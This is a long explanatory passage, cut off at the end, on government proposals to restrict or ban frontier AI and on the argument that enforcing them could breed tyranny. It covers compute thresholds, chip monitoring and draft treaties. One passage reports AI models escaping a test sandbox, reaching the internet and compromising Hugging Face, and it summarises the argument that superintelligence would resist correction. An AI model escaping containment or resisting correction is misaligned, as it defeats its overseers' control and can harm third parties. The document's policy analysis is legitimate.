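# Government bans and limits on AI, and the argument that they could lead to tyranny

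## The proposals to restrict AI and the case against them

Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to restrict artificial intelligence. A restriction here means any binding government limit on building or using AI, from licensing to a ban. Most proposals target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and would not affect spam filters or chess programs. Supporters mainly fear that people will lose control of frontier systems. Some opponents think that fear is overblown. Others partly share it but object that a government powerful enough to hold back AI could use that power against its own citizens. The worst outcome they fear is tyranny, meaning rule that the governed can neither restrain nor remove. Some people expect AI to concentrate power in few hands with or without restrictions, so they see inaction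 as a risk to liberty too.

### Why some people want limits

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways that people cannot stop. The fear arises because developers train a system until it performs well instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply read off what it will pursue in situations the training did not cover. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend, and nobody has yet shown that any method of alignment would hold for a system much more capable than its makers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, laid out the argument in a 2025 essay, "The Problem", and its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case that September in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, AI that far exceeds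 the best humans at nearly all mental work, would end up with goals that nobody chose, would have reason to resist correction, and would succeed. They therefore demand an international halt before anyone builds one.

Events in 2026 moved this argument from essays to legislatures. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists further intrusions by systems from Anthropic and Meta. The damage at Hugging Face was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with the same disposition and more capability could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network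 of hijacked machines.

### The proposals, from mild to severe

The proposals differ chiefly in what a government may do to a developer that wants to go ahead.

The mildest proposals would give the government more information about AI. A bill by Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, would not require companies to disclose anything. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would define best safety practice for each category of risk, and a company whose model met that standard would gain protection from liability under state law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants mandatory disclosure. Frontier developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and report any material change within four business days. The main bill in Congress for such requirements is the FRONTIER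 Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is reworking the bill to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors, and she may go ahead without Obernolte.

Compulsory testing is a middle option between audits and licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which developers would submit every frontier model to CAISI for testing before release. CAISI could not block a release, and once a deadline passed, the developer could release the model even if testing was unfinished. How much such a rule restricts developers depends on how many testers the agency employs.

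Licensing proposals would let officials block AI systems. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted an early American version in 2024. According to a summary reprinted in *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, the draft included hardware monitoring, criminal liability and emergency powers for the administration. Amodei moved towards this position in June 2026, when he called for mandatory tests backed by a power to block dangerous AI, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlined five principles for a statute. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could under these principles stop a release, a training run or even a company's internal use of a model. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if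 a qualified agency so decided, before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. The law would apply only to frontier companies. Amodei still rejects an outright stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

A regulator also needs a rule for which models count. One option is a compute threshold, a legal limit set by the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk" and attaches extra duties to them. A stricter law would forbid training above the threshold. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability but proposes no values for them. OpenAI, also on 30 November, supported limits on how far superintelligence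 may exceed people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the company favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the main yardstick. But OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits, and its published values come from internal code that outsiders cannot check, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. A law based on perplexity would therefore give the regulated company a good deal of say over whether it had broken the law.

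Other proposals would limit computing power. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored a 2026 bill for a moratorium on new data centres. Common Dreams reported that Sanders renewed the demand after the November elections.

A pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or once a stated condition is met. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked laboratories for a six-month pause in an open letter of March 2023. A newer group, Irreplaceable, wants all frontier development to stop so that Congress has time to write good law; its campaign borrows from the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September would pause advanced development until a new federal agency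 had rules and review processes in place. It sets no end date, so the pause would continue indefinitely if the agency never finished its rules. After the pause, every advanced system would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

A single project is an arrangement in which only one body may build frontier AI. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one called MAGIC, a multinational consortium whose member states would enforce a moratorium on frontier AI development by everyone else. In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The programme was meant to win a race, and the commission did not ask Congress to close down private developers.

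A ban forbids a class of AI development indefinitely. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has since called for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is a borderline case. It calls for a prohibition at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do the work safely, which is closer to a pause with very demanding conditions.

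Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit superintelligence. It provides for a cabinet-level agency to enforce the ban, the forced dissolution of companies that break it, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. It would also commit the United States to seeking the same prohibition abroad. Their summary defines superintelligence as any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to have them. Matching people is a much lower bar than far exceeding them, so the agency could plausibly claim authority over systems already on sale.

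None of the stronger measures is close to becoming law. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His administration relies on a voluntary accord with the large developers. It also relies on a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release, which began in June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, by Lau and colleagues' count. Those margins fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and AP found no consensus on which ideas should go into a law. The public is less divided, with 64% of Americans saying in a September AP-NORC poll that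 AI was developing "too fast".

### The argument that restriction leads to tyranny

Some opponents accept that AI can be dangerous and object to the remedy. A critic who answered MIRI's essay online put their case in a form compact enough to number:

1. The danger from AI resembles the danger from powerful people. What goes wrong in human societies comes from the way agents with different aims and unequal power deal with one another. Little of it depends on human biology, so societies that include AI will see the same troubles.
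2. Centralised power has gone very badly in human history.
3. Restriction centralises power. Centralisation means moving decisions about AI, or AI itself, to one authority or one project.
4. Restriction is therefore counterproductive, because it feeds the very kind of danger that it should reduce.

The critic would instead rely on openness, dispersed power, sound institutions and a tightly constrained government, which have protected people from one another. The critic fears a dictator who gains office by promising protection from bad AI and then uses AI to police everyone permanently.

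The critic's argument also depends heavily on a slow takeoff, without recursive self-improvement and with diminishing returns to intelligence. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If that period is long, companies sell their improvements to the wider market, rivals catch up, and AI spreads through the economy as other technologies have. If returns to intelligence diminish, being smarter than everyone else brings less and less advantage. Power then stays dispersed unless someone centralises it, and a government with a mandate to restrict AI is an obvious candidate to do so. But if one system improves itself and leaves all others behind within months, that system, or whoever directs it, becomes the centralised power whether or not a law exists. The argument does not cover this case, and the critic does not claim that it does.

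The condition about self-improvement is already in doubt. Amodei wrote in September that the process was starting across the industry, although he does not think that today's systems can build a successor without people. An essay in the magazine Persuasion, replying to Miotti, denies that runaway self-improvement is possible. It argues that programs that help people write better programs are nearly as old as computing, and that almost every real process settles into an equilibrium. Both could be right, because AI might speed up its own development for some years and then level off. The argument about tyranny depends on how far ahead the leader gets before that happens.

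Even where the condition holds, the conclusion does not follow from the first three premises alone, because a restriction might increase the danger from governments but reduce the danger from AI by more. The two effects therefore have to be compared, and the comparison depends on how likely loss of control is. Researchers such as Paul Christiano take that danger seriously but think it far less likely than MIRI, which considers it nearly certain. The first premise is also disputable, since an AI takeover may differ enough from domination by people to need a different remedy.

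The third premise, that restrictions centralise power, is much truer of some proposals than of others. Requiring quarterly reports centralises almost no power. Licensing gives an agency a veto over a handful of companies, while a single project gives one organisation control of AI itself. A ban that bound everyone, including the state, would leave nobody with superintelligence, but it would centralise the power to inspect and punish. How much power a ban centralises therefore depends a good deal on whether the state exempts itself. The summary by Sanders and Casar forbids superintelligence to any "person or entity" and does not mention the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

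### Who holds which view

Libertarians distrust regulators on principle, and some founders distrust them for business reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei's November essay offers many ideas for controlling AI but none for controlling the regulators who could shut it down. He added that rules written for companies with many lawyers let those companies keep out new competitors. This account comes from *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on the partisan aggregator Freedom Bunker. His question about who controls the regulators is fair regardless of who asks it, but a start-up founder has an obvious interest in the point about competition.

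Open-source developers have a direct stake in these proposals. They release models with open weights, which means they publish the parameters so that anyone can run and change the model. Nobody can recall a model once it is published, so a ban on a class of systems would have to forbid publishing them too. Many of these developers regard wide access as the safeguard, because it prevents any one government or company from having a monopoly.

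Researchers who worry about power concentration, in which a small group gains unchecked power over everyone else, don't fit neatly on either side of this debate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* starts from the observation that soldiers and civil servants check the American executive because they have values of their own, which often differ from the president's. AI systems that did their work might not have such values. This is a reason to fear a government monopoly on AI, but not a reason to oppose restrictions in general. The paper itself proposes a restriction that would give Congress a say over the government's major AI deployments.

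Supporters of a ban include people inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, the Los Angeles Times reported. Some supporters also worry about tyrants, so fear of tyranny is a poor guide to whether someone wants AI restricted. Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, by contrast, expects no superintelligence and sees the whole danger in the people who own the technology; Common Dreams quotes her as blaming "the technofascists" and not the software.

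### What the disagreement is about

Evidence on the underlying dispute, whether AI threatens humanity at all, suggests that something other than how much people value liberty or safety divides the two sides. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests said about AI in episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's reasoning into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises, and a third model reconciled the results. Each premise was classified as a present fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value judgement.

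This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. Of the 209 that concerned existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then compared every optimistic line of reasoning with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same speaker, and found that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%) contradicted each other outright. Within those pairs they looked for root disagreements, the ones that do not depend on any other. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots, compared with 28.6% of the premises, and forecasts made up 25.7% of the roots, compared with 10.7% of the premises. Value judgements were less common among the roots (11.1%) than among the premises (16.6%).

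Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capability will increase gradually enough for safety work to keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun also holds that breakthroughs spread through the industry too fast for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage, and the case against restriction depends on a very similar assumption.

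The study's podcast guests are not a representative sample of the public or the profession. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted lines of reasoning without reservation, which supports the extraction, but the sorting of disagreements is less well tested. Koçak and colleagues also mapped arguments about whether AI is dangerous, while the dispute over tyranny is also about how governments behave, and values may matter more there. Still, disagreements about slow takeoff, recursive self-improvement and returns to intelligence concern forecasts and causes, so evidence can change people's minds about them.

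### The links that have to hold

Restriction would lead to tyranny only if four things happened. First, enforcement would have to require powers wide enough to be dangerous. Second, either those powers would have to be enough to dominate a society by themselves, or the restriction would have to leave frontier AI with a government or a few favoured companies. Third, the people in charge would have to use those powers or that AI against everyone else, and courts, legislatures and elections would have to fail to stop them. Fourth, the outcome would have to reach lock-in, a political order that nobody can reverse from within; otherwise the country would suffer a bad period and recover. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24%. That is well short of likely, but it would be an appalling risk of permanent tyranny. It counts against restriction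 only if the danger is greater than it would be without one, since unrestricted AI may also concentrate power and may escape control.

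## What it takes to enforce a limit on AI

Restrictions can lead to tyranny only through their enforcement, so it matters what a government would have to do. The milder proposals require little enforcement. A law that makes a handful of companies file reports can rely on their records, on auditors and on staff who are willing to speak up. A ban is harder to enforce because the state also has to catch people working in secret before they finish. A ban has to work abroad as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States halted development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

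A paper from MIRI's Technical Governance Team contains the most detailed draft of a ban so far, with fifteen articles. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a similar moratorium two years earlier. Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. The draft's numbers are best guesses, but they are specific enough to test.

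### What officials would count

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, one of the many calculations that make up a training run. The draft forbids any new training run above 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the European Union only adds duties, and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model (about 3×10^24). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller runs would not.

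A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Many of these have open weights, so the draft is only meant to limit how much people improve them.

Officials would also count chips, because nobody can see a calculation from outside a building. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the government had declared to the technical body. Each country would have 120 days to find all such clusters and register the location, type and number of their chips, and would update the register every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and official approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

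Private companies could keep their large data centres and keep running existing models in them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their hardware to a shared site and use it remotely. Monitors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave.

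The most contentious article restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered machines, AI chip manufacturing and more efficient chip designs. Officials would sort this work into "controlled" research, which they would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specialised uses would remain legal. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could redraw the boundary alone, for up to 30 days, before the council had to agree.

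### Reports, inspections and punishments

Before a training run above 10^22 operations, the government concerned would send the technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only techniques from an approved list. If the model later showed worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause.

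Inside the declared data centres, the draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power readings, repeat runs of the work operators report, and a remote switch that would let the council disable chips. Where inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to turn them off. Scher and colleagues say that sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, could get lighter checks, with less physical access for foreign inspectors, though these are the sites that a citizen worried about tyranny would most want watched.

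Research leaves less physical evidence, so enforcing limits on it focuses on people. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to the restricted topics. China and the United States could interview those researchers, follow where they work and place auditors inside selected organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum. Any member could also request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the draft requires the Executive Council to agree unanimously, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its spies and satellites.

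The draft leaves penalties for individuals to national law and specifies only that they be proportionate and strong enough to deter. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. One definition makes prosecution considerably easier by counting anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their actual aim.

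Countries that broke the rules would first face sanctions. If those failed, members could sabotage the offending AI project by cyberattack, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. These measures would also apply to countries that never signed the agreement. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

### How to check a chip

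Inspectors need to learn what a chip has been doing without reading the trade secrets on it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a three-part design. First, software built into each data-centre chip would save a fingerprint of the chip's memory at random moments. Second, the developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the half-finished model. An inspector could then check on neutral computers whether the recorded training run would have produced the fingerprint. Third, governments would keep a directory of who owns which chips, so that nobody could train on hardware unknown to inspectors.

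Inspectors could catch a large training run by checking only a sample of chips, because the run leaves traces on many of them. Shavit assumes a world with 10 million data-centre chips, each about three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10^25 operations that finishes within 30 days needs around 1,300 of them, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 1 in 7,800 chance of having taken part. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one that did, inspectors would need to check about 18,000 chips a month. Allowing for chips that happened to save no fingerprint raises that to about 19,000 a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the world would need about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

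That is a very small bureaucracy, but the number of inspectors needed depends on the size of the run they are trying to detect. A run a tenth as large uses a tenth as many chips, so inspectors have to check ten times as many chips to find one that was used in it. On the same assumptions, enforcing the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 would take about 2,300 inspectors.

The design also has unsolved problems. Nobody has a proven way to stop a developer from forging the training record, and researchers have already fooled the early methods. Many older chips lack the security features. The built-in software cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. The MIRI draft relies on people and cameras on site for now, because Scher and colleagues expect trustworthy on-chip monitoring to take two to five more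 years.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

An H100 does about 4×10^14 useful calculations a second, roughly 40% of its rated maximum, so one chip would need 79 years for a run of 10^24 operations. A thousand chips would need 29 days, and 16 chips, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unregistered, would need five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which runs faster. Few people would start a secret project that would take years.

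The limit on improving older models is much easier to break because it is ten times lower. 16 chips could reach it in about six months, or in 73 days on the faster assumptions. Someone with a legal, unregistered cluster could download a published model and train it past the limit this year. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would not be monitoring the cluster.

The bigger problem is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, it would fall 27-fold in three years, and a cluster of 16 chips could train a model in 67 days that would have taken it five years. The run would use about 3.7×10^22 operations, so it would no longer break the ban, although it would still need approval. After a little over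 four years, training the same model would take fewer than 10^22 operations, and its maker would not need to tell anyone.

The estimate is rough. It comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the required computation halves every 5 to 14 months. After three years, 16 chips would still need about ten months at the slow end of that range, but 12 days at the fast end. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold on its own. A jump like that could catch inspectors by surprise, whereas steady progress would give them time to react.

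A government that wants to hold capability constant can lower the threshold. To catch the 67-day run, inspectors would have to police runs 27 times smaller, which on Shavit's assumptions would take about 63,000 inspectors instead of 2,300. The government can also require smaller clusters to be registered. But keeping an unregistered cluster as slow as it was at the start would mean cutting the limit from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one, so anyone who owned even a single H100 would have to register.

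Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Satellites and power readings can reveal a site with 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find small clusters, police would depend on sales records, informers, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. The paper's timetable lists "Never" for finding single chips. It allows two years for finding every cluster of 16 to 100 chips, although the treaty text requires a complete register within 120 days.

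The remaining option is to restrict the research itself, as the draft does. Scher and colleagues dislike this option but think it is unavoidable. They write that if research continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers. They therefore defend the research ban as a way to avoid mass surveillance of computers. The ban would spare computer owners that surveillance, but researchers would lose the freedom to study and publish certain things.

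The number of people an agency would have to track depends on where officials draw the line. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Tracking 5,000 specialists would intrude on their lives, but almost no one else would notice. However, a small group with a new idea and common hardware might not be among the 5,000, and each time the agency missed such a group, it would have a reason to track more people.

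### The claim that enforcement ends in general surveillance

Some critics think that a government would end up policing everybody's computer to enforce a limit on AI. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes this argument against proposals to license frontier models. Howard, a founder of the teaching site fast.ai, points out that the graphics processors in gaming computers can also train AI, and that in 2023 the world had more computing power in games than in AI. Volunteers could link their machines over the internet, as they already have for scientific projects such as Folding@home, and a limit on data centres would miss any training done this way. Howard concludes that only "global surveillance of all computers" could make such rules work.

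Howard supports his claim with a sentence from Shavit about "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers". But in Shavit's paper, that sentence is about stopping people from misusing existing models. Shavit rejects such policing as unethical and proposes monitoring large training runs because that leaves personal computers alone. The quotation therefore doesn't show that limiting training requires surveillance of homes.

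Howard's argument can still hold without it. If a home computer on an ordinary internet connection does a hundredth of the useful work of an H100, about 8,000 of them could finish a run of 10^24 operations in a year. That is a small number for a volunteer computing project, so Howard is right that the hardware exists. Coordinating the machines is harder, because they have to exchange huge amounts of data over connections far slower than the links inside a data centre. An organiser would also have to recruit thousands of people without the police noticing. The police could go after the organisers and the shared software without searching every home, though they would probably miss some.

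The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general version of the worry in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from easily available materials. Punishing people afterwards would be useless, so governments would need "preventive policing", which means watching everyone closely enough to stop any person or small group before they act. He sketches an extreme form in which each citizen wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer when something looks suspicious.

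Bostrom does not say that we live in such a world, and he acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could itself support a despot. His argument applies to AI only if a few people with ordinary equipment can build something catastrophic. Frontier training currently takes thousands of specialised chips, so AI does not meet that condition. It would if algorithms kept improving for long enough and the resulting systems were as dangerous as MIRI fears. Anyone who accepts both premises has to take preventive policing seriously, even if they dislike it.

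Controls on data-centre chips alone also face an objection. Uranium, to which supporters often compare AI chips, has only two major uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work, much of it private, and inspectors need some view of the permitted work to find the forbidden work. Shavit's fingerprints and neutral computers would limit what inspectors see, but they are still largely a research plan. Whoever controlled access to the chips would also have power over every business that depended on them.

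Such a system can also outlast the government that built it. A careful administration might use the chip register, the list of researchers and the remote switch only as the law intended, but its successor could use them to cut off a newspaper's computing power or question researchers who had criticised it. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft contains elements "that could be misused for authoritarian abuse", but argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a much larger risk of such abuse.

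### How long it is enough to watch the chips

For now, there is a strong case that enforcement can stay narrow. Nearly all AI chips come through a few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China's own industry is an exception, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into the country. Even so, one H100 draws about as much power as an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them therefore uses as much as a small city, and governments can find it without entering anyone's house.

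How long this remains enough depends on how fast algorithms improve and how capable a model must be to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10^24 to leave a margin, since they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms. Models might become dangerous only at a capability that takes 10 or 100 times as much computation today. The table shows how many years of unrestricted research it would take before an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach each level within a year of running. The columns cover the range of rates of algorithmic improvement that Ho and colleagues found.

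| Computation needed today | Efficiency grows 1.8× a year | 3× a year | 5.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 2.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 10^25 operations | 6.6 years | 3.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 10^26 operations | 10.4 years | 5.6 years | 3.7 years |

These figures are approximate. They may be too pessimistic, since they assume that methods developed on huge clusters work just as well on 16 chips, but they also leave out sudden jumps in progress. Home computers would take longer to catch up. If a good one does a tenth of an H100's work, it would need about six years of threefold annual progress before it could match the results of today's 10^24 run within a year, and about ten years for a 10^26 run. So Howard's claim that enforcement requires policing every computer is wrong for now, but it could become true within a decade or so if nothing slowed the research.

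The research ban is meant to stop algorithms from improving, but a weakness in it has grown since the draft came out. Scher and colleagues assumed, based on the systems of August 2025, that existing models could not do much AI research themselves. They warned that an agreement reached after that point would need more invasive measures. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If existing models can find better algorithms, a ban on human research doesn't stop progress. Inspectors would also have to check what people use those models for, which would bring enforcement much closer to ordinary users than any register of chips.

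The length of a restriction therefore matters about as much as its severity. A pause of two or three years could probably rely on monitoring chip factories and large data centres, provided danger starts well above 10^24. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Over that time, chip monitoring alone would fail at any of these rates of progress, and the state would have to either succeed in controlling research or monitor ever smaller machines.

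## How restriction can leave AI in few hands

Chip registers and inspectors can stop most people from building frontier AI, but somebody may still be allowed to build or use it. People use the word "ban" both for a law that denies superintelligence to everyone and for one that exempts the government. Those who argue about bans and tyranny often have different kinds of ban in mind.

### Who still has powerful AI afterwards

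If everyone obeyed a complete ban, nobody would have superintelligence, so the ban's supporters have a good reply to the charge that they would hand it to the state. Everyone would keep the models they already had, so whoever had the best one when the ban took effect would keep that lead but could not legally extend it by much.

The reply is weaker if somebody cheats, because a party that breaks the ban while everyone else obeys it gains a monopoly. The cheat would most likely be a government, since governments can hide a data centre behind military secrecy, and the MIRI draft allows lighter checks at such sites. So a complete ban keeps superintelligence out of everyone's hands only as far as inspectors can verify compliance.

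A ban that exempted the armed forces or the intelligence agencies would create a state monopoly. The Sanders–Casar summary leaves open whether there would be such an exemption, but laws already in force or about to take effect show what one might look like. Illinois, California and New York all exclude lawful federal activity from the "catastrophic risks" that their AI laws cover, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). States have little power over federal agencies anyway, and the exclusion does little harm while private companies may build the same systems. In a ban, the same clause would make the federal government the only lawful owner of superintelligence. An exemption for research has a similar problem, because somebody has to choose the researchers, and a system built for study can also do other work.

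Licensing limits frontier AI to the companies that officials choose to license. A single project leaves it with one organisation. Reporting and audit rules don't change who has it. The number of independent owners matters because owners can compete with one another, expose one another's abuses and refuse to help a government that asks for something illegal.

### The full model and the filtered service

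Howard's main argument against licensing concerns this difference in access. "Frontier AI Regulation", the 2023 white paper he was answering, proposed safety standards for frontier models and suggested licences for releasing them and perhaps for developing them. Howard argues that no developer can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no manufacturer can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. In his view, developers could therefore meet a strict safety standard only by keeping the model itself private and giving the public a filtered service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

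People inside the company would still have the full model. They could use it without the filters, study its internal workings and fine-tune it (train it further) for their own purposes. They could also use it to build the next model faster than outsiders could, so their advantage would grow. If AI became powerful enough, nobody without the full model could compete with them.

Howard expects rich outsiders, such as companies and governments, to train their own models, which he thought would cost about $100 million each in 2023. Others would steal one, since a model is only a long list of numbers and copying it costs almost nothing. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the companies that owned the models or at the licensing agency, which would be worth controlling because it would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world. The companies could also shape what everyone else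 reads and believes, because so much information would pass through their models.

The argument depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. If progress levels off, Howard expects nothing worse than some unnecessary rules and a market that favours a few companies, which he says people could live with. Anyone who uses his argument therefore cannot dismiss the dangers of AI on the grounds that it will never become very powerful, though they need not believe that it would escape human control.

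The fear of theft is also in some tension with the fear of monopoly. If models leak easily, more people will have them, and no company will keep its advantage for long. Howard's bad outcome requires leaks that reach criminals and spies but not ordinary citizens. This could well happen, since a thief has good reason to keep a valuable model to themselves. But that makes his argument narrower than the claim that licensing always concentrates power.

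By 2026, part of what Howard feared had happened without any licensing law. Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Among the company's newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 is still limited to a small group of users, and everyone else gets the more restricted Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI similarly gives a small group the full cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra, while the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

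Howard was right that the public would get a weaker version of the most dangerous systems, but wrong to treat this mainly as a product of regulation. The companies chose to limit the public versions themselves, and repealing or rejecting licensing laws would not make them stop. So far the difference concerns dangerous abilities such as hacking, and the public can still use these models for most other work.

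A licensing law could still make matters worse. Today a competitor is free to build an equally capable model and publish its weights, which would end the advantage of those with privileged access. A law that required filters would forbid publishing the weights, because nobody can enforce a filter on a model that people run on their own machines. The companies' present limits on access would then become permanent, and officials would have a say in who got privileged access.

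### One Western project or several

Access would be narrowest if a government merged all the developers or closed all but one. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single project with several competing ones. By "Western" they mostly mean American. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can.

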